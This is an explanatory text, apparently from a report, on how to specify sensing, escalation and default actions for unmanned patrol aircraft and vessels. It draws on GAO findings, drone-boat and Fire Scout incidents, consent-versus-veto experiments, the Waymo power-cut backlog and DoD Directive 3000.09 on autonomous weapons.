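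A better sensor would not easily change that conclusion. Detection at 3.54 kilometres would be enough only if the operator were free at that moment. With five aircraft, an aircraft waits about a minute on average for the operator, which raises the necessary detection range to almost 11 kilometres.

The budget also limits how fast an intruder the on-board reaction can handle. With 12.5 seconds for the response and detection at three kilometres, the aircraft can just avoid an intruder flying at 190 metres per second, which closes at 240. A faster jet would arrive before the aircraft finished its turn. The requirement therefore has to specify the fastest intruder the aircraft must avoid, and the operating conditions should keep the aircraft away from places where faster ones fly.

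According to the U.S. Air Force report, systems may have to act by themselves when there is too little time for a person to respond or a collision is imminent. Its example is the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which continuously projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last possible instant, and then returns control to the pilot with the wings level. The report adds that such a system should clearly display what it is doing and allow manual override. Over a link with a two-second delay, the patrol operator could override an unnecessary turn but could do little to help when a turn was needed.

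### Detecting aircraft that do not broadcast their position

In aviation, this whole chain is called detect and avoid. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why can't large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* describes it as an electronic replacement for some of the awareness a pilot gets by looking outside. The system detects traffic, works out whether the flight paths conflict, and moves the aircraft away if they do. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart in some controlled airspace, but elsewhere the drone may meet traffic that nobody is separating.

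Detection is easiest when the other aircraft broadcasts its position. Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B, which transmits their satellite-derived position, height and speed at least once a second. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how small drones can detect aircraft with and without it. US rules don't require ADS-B on many gliders and balloons, or on crop dusters and some helicopters that stay low and outside certain airspace. Some military and law enforcement aircraft may switch it off. These are often the aircraft that a low-flying drone is likely to meet.

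By December 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and most of them relied on receiving ADS-B. Officials at the US Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way to detect and avoid other aircraft. The alternatives have limits too:

| Method | What it can detect | Limits reported to GAO |
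|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Broadcasting aircraft, a few miles away | Hills block the signal; jamming and false satellite signals corrupt it |
| Camera | Aircraft that don't broadcast | Confuses birds with aircraft; clouds interfere |
| Acoustic sensor | Engine and propeller noise | Picks up wind and road traffic; works best in quiet places |
| Ground radar | Nearby aircraft, day and night | Can have a short range; hard to move |

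Private pilots' groups told GAO that ADS-B plus a second method is safest. One drone company objected that extra equipment makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. GAO interviewed only 25 organisations and did not choose a representative sample, so these opinions don't show which side is right. The weight argument is weaker for the patrol aircraft, because a long-range aircraft can probably carry a camera and because shore-based radar is unlikely to cover its whole area.

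The type of intruder also affects who can decide. If ADS-B reveals an intruder at eight kilometres, the two aircraft meet after 67 seconds. A response through the operator takes 29.5 seconds, which leaves 37 to spare, but in the queueing model for five aircraft, 31 percent of requests wait longer than 37 seconds. The unmanned aircraft could ask the operator about a broadcasting intruder, but it would still need to turn by itself if no answer came in time.

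Update rates matter as well as range. GAO notes that radar provides a new position only every five to 12 seconds. At 12-second intervals, three detections take 24 seconds, which is almost all the time available for an intruder first detected at three kilometres.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed new right-of-way rules and a requirement that drones flying beyond their operator's sight detect and avoid other aircraft. It also wants a future system in which all aircraft share their positions electronically. GAO found that the agency had not set out specific actions or technical milestones for including drones, and recommended that it do so. The Department of Transportation agreed. Until such a system exists, a buyer should assume that some aircraft will not share their positions.

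### Collision rules at sea

The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other available means. A vessel must assume there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel doesn't appreciably change. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both must turn to starboard. When they cross, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. It should act early and make a change large enough for the other vessel to notice.

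Software can measure a bearing, but "early" and "large enough" need numbers before anyone can test them. A requirement might specify a turn of at least 30 degrees, begun at least a kilometre away.

A collision on Lake Erie in August 2024 shows what can happen without a lookout. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, a 16-foot uncrewed research boat was holding its position with its navigation cameras off while its remote pilot worked from home. A 45-foot motorboat ran over it at about 20 knots. The uncrewed boat was a total loss, and the motorboat's operator suffered minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that nobody had adequately monitored the uncrewed boat or kept a proper lookout.

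The boat was keeping to its plan, which was to stay put. A motorboat at 20 knots needs about 49 seconds to cover 500 metres, so a person ashore could have had time to respond to an alarm, for example by sounding the boat's horn if it had one. A human could therefore have made the decision, but only if the system detected the motorboat automatically or somebody was watching.

The NTSB also found that the uncrewed boat was too hard for others to notice. It rose only a foot above the water, and the waves were three feet high. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports six recommendations for making such boats easier to perceive and safer to operate. A requirement should therefore also specify how visible the vehicle must be to others by eye, radar and radio.

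### The 2025 drone boat accidents

Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests off California in the summer of 2025. In July, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies made the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on course afterwards.

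This accident is relevant to the requirement to detect a stationary obstacle and react in time. At 22 knots, a boat covers 200 metres in about 18 seconds. The public accounts don't establish whether the moving boat failed to detect the other, classified it wrongly, or chose to avoid it too late. If the requirement sets a time limit for each step and the boat logs when each step happens, investigators can find out which one failed. The accident is also relevant to self-monitoring, because a boat that detects that it has stalled can warn nearby vessels.

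In the earlier accident, on 23 June, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but did not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The drone boat needed to detect that it was under tow and keep its engine off, and better detection of other vessels would not have prevented the accident.

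One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Military Times, 2026) reports that by July 2026 US forces had used three of Saronic's Corsair boats in combat and BlackSea's GARC in a live-fire exercise. Neither the combat use nor the exercise tested whether the boats could avoid a stalled vessel.

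### When the aircraft avoids threats itself

Moving the reaction on board saves time but may leave the operator less aware of what is happening. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues tested this in a Georgia Tech flight simulator in their 2024 study, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*. Twenty-eight people each played an analyst aboard a surveillance aircraft, searching a coastline for armed ships among fishing and cargo vessels. Flying into an armed ship's weapon range damaged the aircraft.

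One automated pilot flew a fixed pattern of waypoints, and the analyst had to redirect it around the threats. The other avoided the threats itself, using a path planner and control barrier functions. Roughly, these functions limit how fast the aircraft may approach a danger zone, and the limit falls as the aircraft gets closer. If the limit were a tenth of the remaining distance per second, the aircraft could approach at 50 metres per second from 500 metres away, but at only 10 metres per second from 100 metres away. The software then changes the original command as little as possible while respecting the limit for every zone.

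Each person flew with both pilots, at low and high workload. With few ships, damage was negligible with either pilot. With more and faster ships, damage rose under the waypoint pilot, while the avoiding pilot kept it low in most runs. Missions took longer with the avoiding pilot. At high workload, scores that weighted damage and time equally varied less from person to person with the avoiding pilot. The middle half of its scores spanned 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 for the waypoint pilot.

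At high workload, the analysts seemed less aware of the situation when they flew with the avoiding pilot. Only 44.4 percent passed a question about the situation afterward, compared with 70.3 percent after flying with the waypoint pilot. At low workload there was no difference. Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked at the control display just as much with either pilot, so any loss was in understanding rather than attention.

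However, this is weak evidence of a loss. The sample question for one condition asks how many red targets appeared, while the other asks which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may be harder to answer. The percentages also match 19 and 12 people out of 27, a difference of seven answers. Testers who want to measure an operator's awareness should ask several questions in each condition and keep them equivalent across conditions.

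The study's more useful finding for a requirement is that the software sometimes failed without warning. When danger zones overlapped or ships closed in from several sides, it sometimes found no command that respected every limit, and the aircraft flew on into weapon range unless the analyst noticed and took over. Some analysts did not, even though they were aboard, with no link delay and only one aircraft to watch.

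An aircraft that avoids hazards by itself therefore has to detect when it has run out of safe options and alert a person early enough to help. If the patrol aircraft is flying straight at a closed area, it has to warn the operator at least 1.3 kilometres before the boundary, because the link and the operator's decision take 17 seconds and the turn needs another 441 metres. If the operator is busy, the warning has to come much earlier.

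## Deciding when the system must ask a human

An aircraft that can no longer find a safe path clearly has to alert its operator, but for most decisions it is harder to tell whether a human is needed. Escalation means passing a decision to a human with the authority to make it. A requirement for escalation has to specify when the aircraft asks, whom it asks, and what it does if nobody answers.

### Three grounds for asking

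A system may need to ask because it lacks the authority to decide, because it lacks confidence in its own answer, or because it has left the conditions its engineers designed it for. Suppose engineers have moved ship identification aboard the patrol aircraft, so that it classifies most vessels itself. Its requests might then look like this:

| Ground | Example | Who receives the request | What that person decides |
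|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Following a suspicious boat would mean breaking off the patrol | Duty officer | Whether to follow the boat |
| Confidence | A small boat could be drifting or at anchor | Operator | Which it is |
| Conditions | Visibility has dropped below the approved five kilometres | Operator | How to get back to clear air |

The system must ask a human if even one reason for asking applies. The aircraft might be almost certain that a boat is carrying smugglers but have no authority to follow it. In fog, it might classify vessels confidently but wrongly, because engineers developed its software with images from clear days.

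The system needs to send each request to the right person. An operator who receives a request to break off the patrol can only forward it to the duty officer, and the deadline may pass in the meantime. If every unclear photograph went to the duty officer, that officer would have less time for the decisions nobody else can make.

When visibility drops below five kilometres, the operator can't let the aircraft fly on, because the limit is part of the aircraft's approval. The operator can only choose how the aircraft gets back to clear air. The aircraft should therefore start its default action without waiting for an answer.

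### What a request must contain

A request should describe the situation, the options, the deadline and the default action, which is what the aircraft will do if nobody answers. "Boat detected, proceed?" leaves the reader to find out everything else, which takes time. A more useful request to the duty officer might contain:

- Situation: an eight-metre boat without lights is leaving the search area.
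- Options: follow it for 20 minutes, which leaves 60 kilometres of the patrol unflown, or stay and report its course.
- Deadline: 109 seconds from now.
- Default action: stay inside the search area.

The deadline depends on the last moment when the default action still works. Here the aircraft is six kilometres from the edge of its search area and flying straight towards it, so it must start turning within 111 seconds. The link delay takes two of those seconds. If several requests are waiting, the display should sort them by deadline and consequence, because the oldest request may not be the most urgent.

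A late approval can be dangerous because the situation may have changed. If the duty officer approves the pursuit ten minutes late, the aircraft may no longer have the fuel for it. The aircraft should reject an expired answer and ask again if the option is still open.

### When asking is worth the cost

A simple comparison of losses gives a rule for requests caused by low confidence. Let p be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong and h the probability that the human's is wrong. Let L be the loss from an error and c the loss from asking, which includes the operator's time and any harm from the delay.

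If the machine decides, the expected cost is p × L. If it asks, the expected cost is h × L + c. It should therefore ask when

(p − h) × L > c.

Suppose a wrong identification sends a patrol boat on a wasted 100-minute trip, the operator takes two minutes to answer, and a minute of the boat's time is worth the same as a minute of the operator's. If the operator is wrong 1 percent of the time and the aircraft is wrong with probability p, the aircraft should ask when (p − 0.01) × 100 > 2, or when p is above 3 percent.

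The threshold is h + c/L, so it changes with the stakes and the operator's workload. If an error lost 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the aircraft should ask whenever p was above 1.2 percent. If an error still lost 100 minutes but a long queue raised the time lost by asking from two minutes to ten, the threshold would rise from 3 to 11 percent.

The two possible errors often have different costs. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a boat is in distress, ignoring a boat in distress costs 1,000, and visiting a boat that needs no help costs 100. Ignoring the boat has an expected cost of 50 and visiting it 95, so an aircraft deciding alone should ignore it. But asking a person who is wrong 1 percent of the time costs only about 3.5, including the two minutes it takes, so the aircraft should ask even though it is 95 percent sure that nothing is wrong.

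The human error rate must be measured on the cases that the machine would refer. An operator who is wrong about 1 percent of all photographs might be wrong about 10 percent of the blurred ones, and the threshold for blurred photographs would then be 12 percent. The rate also depends on how the display presents the question. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments with a target-recognition device. People who made their own decision before seeing the device's answer tended to keep to it, even when the device was more accurate. People who saw the answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much. If the operator just agrees with the aircraft's suggestion, h equals p and asking achieves nothing.

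### Why the machine's confidence must be accurate

The aircraft can only estimate p, so the rule works only if those estimates are well calibrated. For example, about 3 percent of the answers to which the software gives a 3 percent chance of error should be wrong.

Overconfidence leads to a greater loss than underconfidence in this example. If the aircraft estimates its chance of error at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent, it decides by itself, with an expected loss of 10 instead of the 3 from asking. If it estimates 5 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, it asks, with a loss of 3 instead of the expected 1 from deciding by itself.

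To check calibration, a test engineer groups answers by the software's estimated chance of error and counts the errors in each group. This takes a lot of data. If the estimates are accurate, 1,000 answers with an estimated 3 percent chance of error should contain about 30 errors, and between 20 and 40 would be unsurprising. Among 100 answers, anything from zero to six errors would be unsurprising, so the engineer could hardly distinguish a true error rate of 1 percent from one of 5 percent.

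Confidence estimates that are calibrated in clear weather may not be calibrated in fog. The aircraft should therefore not use the rule when it is outside its approved conditions, even if its software's confidence estimate is high.

The rule can't settle questions of authority either. If the machine makes fewer errors than the human, p − h is negative, and the rule never favours asking, however high the stakes. But a duty officer keeps the right to decide whether to break off a patrol even if software predicts the right answer more often. Some decisions stay with people for reasons of law, accountability or command, most seriously the use of force. The requirement should list these decisions, and the aircraft should refer them to a human whatever its confidence.

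### When most requests are false

Suppose one contact in 200 matters, because it is a boat in distress or a smuggler. The aircraft's detector flags 95 percent of the contacts that matter and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 10,000 contacts:

- 50 matter, and the detector flags 47.5 of them on average.
- 9,950 don't matter, and it flags 497.5 of them.

That makes 545 requests, of which 47.5, or about 9 percent, concern contacts that matter. The rest are false alarms, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of contacts correctly, because contacts that don't matter are so much more common.

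If the five patrol aircraft together find 200 contacts an hour, the operator receives about 11 requests an hour, and one of them is real. At two minutes each, the requests take 22 minutes. Under the sample requirement, navigation may already take 40 minutes of the operator's hour, which leaves only 20 minutes for requests.

False alarms make people take alarms less seriously. Chen and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. In the experiments they review, false alarms reduced compliance and missed events reduced reliance. In one experiment, false alarms also reduced reliance. If the patrol operator opened only half the requests, the detector and operator together would find fewer than half of the contacts that matter.

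Chen and colleagues also cite an analysis in which aids less than about 70 percent reliable were worse than no aid. Buyers should be careful with this figure, because a supplier could describe the patrol detector as 95 percent reliable, which is different from the share of its requests that are real. The requirement should state both numbers.

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the detector flagged every contact that matters but still wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, only about 9 percent of requests would concern contacts that matter. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 0.5 percent would raise that share to 49 percent.

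The aircraft could also take a second look from another angle and ask the operator only if it flags the contact both times. If the errors in the two looks were independent, 64 percent of requests would be real, and the operator would receive about 1.4 an hour. But the aircraft would miss nearly 10 percent of the contacts that matter instead of 5 percent. The actual improvement would be smaller, because the detector may wrongly flag an oddly shaped fishing boat from both angles.

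The asking rule gives a threshold of 3 percent, so a request with a 9 percent chance of being real is still worth making. But that threshold is calculated for an operator who is wrong only 1 percent of the time. If frequent false requests made the operator careless and raised the error rate to 7 percent, the threshold would rise to 9 percent and the requests would barely be worth making. Engineers should therefore measure the operator's error rate over a full shift, at the expected number of requests per hour.

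Some false requests do less damage than others. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which alarms that were legitimate but required no action increased people's trust and their compliance with later alarms. A request that includes evidence of why the aircraft flagged a boat, such as a photograph of someone waving, may therefore preserve trust even if the person was only greeting the aircraft.

### Consent and veto

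The aircraft can wait for approval before it acts, which researchers call management by consent, or it can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless somebody objects, which they call management by exception. If the operator doesn't respond, the aircraft acts only under management by exception.

Operators will often not answer a request before its deadline. In the queueing model for five aircraft, about 32 percent of requests wait more than 30 seconds before the operator looks at them. If the deadline were 30 seconds, a system that needs consent would not take those actions, while a system that acts unless vetoed would take them all without anyone having considered them.

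The aircraft should treat silence as permission only if the control station has confirmed that the request is on the operator's screen. Otherwise, a broken link would look the same as an operator with no objection.

An operator can approve an action without thinking about it. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation in which pilots under time pressure often failed to notice conflicts before they consented, especially when the automation did more than they expected. They also cite a survey in which most airline pilots preferred consent under normal circumstances, but preferred veto when they were short of time, when their workload was high, or when the task was very complex or not critical.

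### The MIT experiment

Cummings and Mitchell's study of waiting times, which used four simulated aircraft, also tested how people perform with a veto. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the full results. Nine of the 12 participants were officers or trainee officers. Each session had 19 targets, with seven unexpected changes to the plan in the quieter session and 13 in the busier one. The displays were a table, a plain coloured timeline, one that suggested schedule changes and one that fired unless the operator vetoed it.

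When a change removed a target from the list, the operator had to stop the attack on it, and striking it counted as a serious error.

In the busier session, people with the veto display scored significantly higher than those with the display that suggested schedule changes, but not significantly higher than those with the table or the plain timeline. Observers also rated the veto display group best at understanding the current situation, perhaps because that group had fewer routine actions to carry out.

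The data don't support the warning in the report's summary that the veto display led to more strikes on the wrong targets. The experiment had only eight such strikes, one in the quieter sessions and seven in the busier ones. The difference between displays was far from statistically significant (p = 0.878), and the table display also did badly. The experiment gives some evidence that people make more of these errors when they have more changes to handle.

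People with the veto display correctly cancelled an action 13 times but used the veto box only five times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that participants understood the problem. It is also a reason to test every way of stopping an action, including those designers expect people to use less.

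The experiment can't show whether veto is better than consent, because no display proposed an action and waited for approval. With the other three displays, people armed and fired the weapons themselves.

### A comparison of consent and veto in drone teams

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment in which people supervised four simulated drones that looked for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The analysis covers 41 people, each of whom flew four five-minute missions. In the manual condition, the drones found soldiers and the person classified them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the advice condition, the drones suggested a classification. In the consent condition, the drones filled in the classification and the person confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drones classified each soldier without waiting, and the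 person could correct the classification afterwards.

The software was deliberately imperfect. In each mission, the drones missed two targets, and in every condition except manual they also mislabelled two. At the end, the person chose a route for the convoy.

| Condition | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Stress score | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
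| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

Consent and veto both gave significantly better results than manual and advice for identification, workload and stress, but did not differ significantly from each other. Under veto, people left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants became complacent, but don't report a significance test for either of these two results.

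Advice was surprisingly unhelpful because people still had to select each classification themselves, and some found that the suggestions made them doubt their own judgement. A patrol aircraft may therefore save the operator more time by filling in its best guess and asking for confirmation than by only offering a suggestion.

The experiment is a limited guide to longer patrols because five minutes is too short for people to become bored. The analysis also left out six people with extreme trust scores or numbers of manual photographs, who may be the people designers most need to know about. The word "veto" also means something different here than in the MIT experiment, since a person can correct a wrong label afterwards but can't undo a missile strike.

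Earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues review don't settle the question either. Missions were most efficient with consent in a 2002 experiment, but consent was not significantly better than veto in a 2004 follow-up.

### Choosing between them

Designers can decide separately for each action whether the system must ask a human. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and asked 13 of them how people and automation should divide future tasks. They gave the 13 experts four criteria: how much experience the task requires, how much the right answer depends on context, how much information someone must process at once, and how serious a failure would be.

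These criteria favour consent for actions that need judgement or could cause serious harm, and veto for routine ones. For the patrol aircraft, it is also useful to ask whether someone can reverse the action and how much harm a delay would do. Descending to photograph a boat is easy to reverse, and the boat may be gone a minute later, so veto is reasonable. Asking the coastguard to send a boat is hard to reverse, so the aircraft should wait for consent. If a decision is both urgent and irreversible, neither method is safe with a busy operator, so somebody has to choose a default action in advance or assign a person to watch that aircraft.

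### Default actions and when they are dangerous

An aircraft needs a default action for each unanswered request, and another for the loss of its link. The operator can still see the aircraft and intervene later if a request goes unanswered, but nobody can correct a bad default once the link fails.

| Default | When it usually works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Open water or empty airspace | The vehicle blocks others, a storm is approaching, or fuel is low |
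| Continue | Brief interruptions on a checked route | The plan no longer suits the conditions, or the route leads out of the permitted area |
| Return | A clear route and enough fuel | The route crosses a storm or closed airspace, or the aircraft has the wrong position |
| Land | Clear ground below | There is water, traffic or people below |

A helicopter can hold by hovering, but the patrol aircraft has to circle, and its fuel limits how long it can do so. If it is 200 kilometres from base with three hours of fuel left, it needs about 67 minutes to return and must keep 45 minutes in reserve, so it can circle for at most 68 minutes. Landing is a last resort because it would mean losing the aircraft in the sea.

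A sequence of defaults is often safer than a single one. The patrol aircraft could continue for a minute in case the link comes back, then circle, then return while it still has enough fuel. If all five aircraft lost their links at once, they would need separate holding heights and arrival times.

### The Fire Scout that did not return

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost its link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout unmanned helicopter about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, according to the Navy's account in FlightGlobal. The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost the link, but it flew northwest instead.

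The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 kilometres) into restricted airspace, according to the Navy's Captain Tim Dunigan, quoted in The Register (2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from Washington. Commanders considered shooting it down, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby field. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, which cites a New York Times report.

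Returning to base was a sensible default, but the software failed to carry it out. An admiral blamed a "software logic flaw". A default for lost links therefore needs as much testing as any other function, including flights in which engineers deliberately cut the link.

The second control station also mattered because it gave people another way to regain control. The patrol aircraft would fly 90 kilometres in 30 minutes, so its operators would need a backup station ready before takeoff.

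### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

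Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission a more detailed account. The cars detected some unlit signals as early as noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Not all these stops were at unlit signals, and Waymo says it can't be certain without expert review that the cars needed help each time.

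In Fortune (2025), self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, since a process that had worked in smaller power cuts failed when too many cars needed it at once. But the cars' default action of holding in place was also part of the problem. Holding is usually safe for an aircraft over empty water, but a car that holds at a junction blocks other traffic. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that some of the stalled cars blocked emergency crews and public transport. This made Waymo's hotline for first responders more necessary, but according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on it.

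The queueing model for the patrol aircraft does not predict such a surge, because it assumes that each aircraft requests help independently of the others. Suppose fog reaches all five at once and each sends a request that takes two minutes to answer. The last aircraft flies 24 kilometres during its eight-minute wait. The average wait is four minutes, compared with one minute when requests are independent.

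Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask less often. One human decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers. But a wrong decision affects every car in the area, so each marking should cover a limited area and expire unless somebody renews it.

Missy Cummings, one of the researchers behind the MIT experiment, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help. A useful rule would require a test in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once.

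### Writing the escalation requirement

For the patrol aircraft, the requirement might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

*The aircraft asks the duty officer before it breaks off a patrol, and the operator before it leaves its search area. It asks the operator to identify a vessel when its own chance of error is above 3 percent. The five aircraft together make no more than four identification requests an hour on average. Each request shows the situation, the options, the deadline and the default action. If several aircraft ask for the same reason within a minute, the control station combines their requests. If nobody answers, the aircraft stays in its search area and continues its approved plan. If it has had no link for 60 seconds, it circles at a point the operator approved before takeoff, then returns while it has enough fuel to land with 45 minutes in reserve.*

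Four identification requests at two minutes each take eight minutes of the operator's hour. Adding the 40 minutes allowed for navigation brings the total to 48 minutes, or 80 percent. This exceeds the 70 percent at which performance dropped in the studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell. If the buyer reduced the navigation limit from eight minutes per aircraft to six, the total would be 38 minutes, or 63 percent.

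## Applying the definition to weapons

An operator who is too busy to answer the unarmed patrol aircraft may lose track of a smuggler. If the aircraft carried missiles and treated silence as permission to fire, it could kill the wrong people before the operator answered. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for such weapons and classifies them by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

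### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from a person. Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count as autonomous, and the directive calls them "operator-supervised".

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It can still be highly automated. It may find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile.

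A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. A type of vessel doesn't qualify. If an operator orders an attack on any fast attack boat in an area and the aircraft picks the boats, the aircraft is an autonomous weapon.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are, as well as cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The patrol aircraft has been outside the directive so far because it is unarmed. But the directive covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so even a weapon that only disabled engines could bring the aircraft within it.

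If a navy buys the aircraft and arms it, the aircraft's class can change even though it still takes six minutes of the operator's time per hour for navigation, stays within two kilometres of its track, and needs 12.5 seconds to confirm and avoid an intruder.

| How the aircraft attacks | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It carries no weapon | Outside the directive | No |
| The operator marks one boat and the missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
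| The aircraft proposes a boat and waits for approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The aircraft chooses a boat and fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| The aircraft attacks any boat of a given type, with no link to the operator | Autonomous | Yes |
| The aircraft fires at a drone that is attacking it, and the operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, because the directive exempts this kind of defence |

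The version that waits for approval and the version that fires after ten seconds could run the same software and show the operator the same picture. They differ only in what they do when the operator doesn't answer. So escalation is the only one of the four criteria that affects a weapon's class.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review for autonomous weapons, even if its crew always uses the semi-autonomous mode. A supplier could therefore change the aircraft's class by adding one setting to its software.

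### Missiles that search for their target

Some missiles start looking for their target only after launch. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected target when it switches on.

Suppose the operator selects a boat 20 kilometres away and the missile flies at 250 metres per second. The missile arrives after 80 seconds, during which a boat moving at 15 metres per second can travel 1.2 kilometres. The seeker may then have to search a circle of that radius, which covers about 4.5 square kilometres. If other boats are spread at random, the chance that the circle contains at least one of them is 0.9 percent on open water with one per 500 square kilometres, and 36 percent near a harbour with one per ten square kilometres. The directive doesn't specify an acceptable chance, but it would be hard to argue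 that the operator had really selected the missile's target near the harbour.

The problem grows with time. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation that aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if the swarm breaks the laws of war in doing so.

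In 20 minutes, the boat in the patrol example could travel 18 kilometres in any direction. A circle with that radius covers about 1,000 square kilometres and would contain two other boats on average, even on open water. A requirement should therefore limit how old the operator's selection may be when the weapon acts on it.

### What the directive requires

Weapons of every class must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement by the US mission to the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers everything from ship defences to small drones, but a test engineer can't measure an "appropriate" level of judgment.

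Other parts of the directive are closer to the four criteria. A weapon must complete its attack within a time frame and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This limits departures from the plan and sets a default action, because a weapon that has reached its limits may not continue if the operator doesn't respond.

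The directive's requirements for noticing and reacting are less exact, and it sets no detection rate or reaction time. Before development, reviewers check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

The directive does the least to protect the operator's attention. It requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will perform, and it requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But it doesn't limit the number of weapons per operator or set a minimum time for a decision.

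Testers must use realistic conditions and opponents who adapt, and must look for unexpected behaviour. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. If a weapon is later changed, they must test it again to check that the changes haven't weakened its safety features. The directive accepts some risk and sets no specific threshold for passing. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

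Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. They check the provisions for human judgment, limits on time and area, safety and security measures, testing and the legal review. Before fielding, they also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

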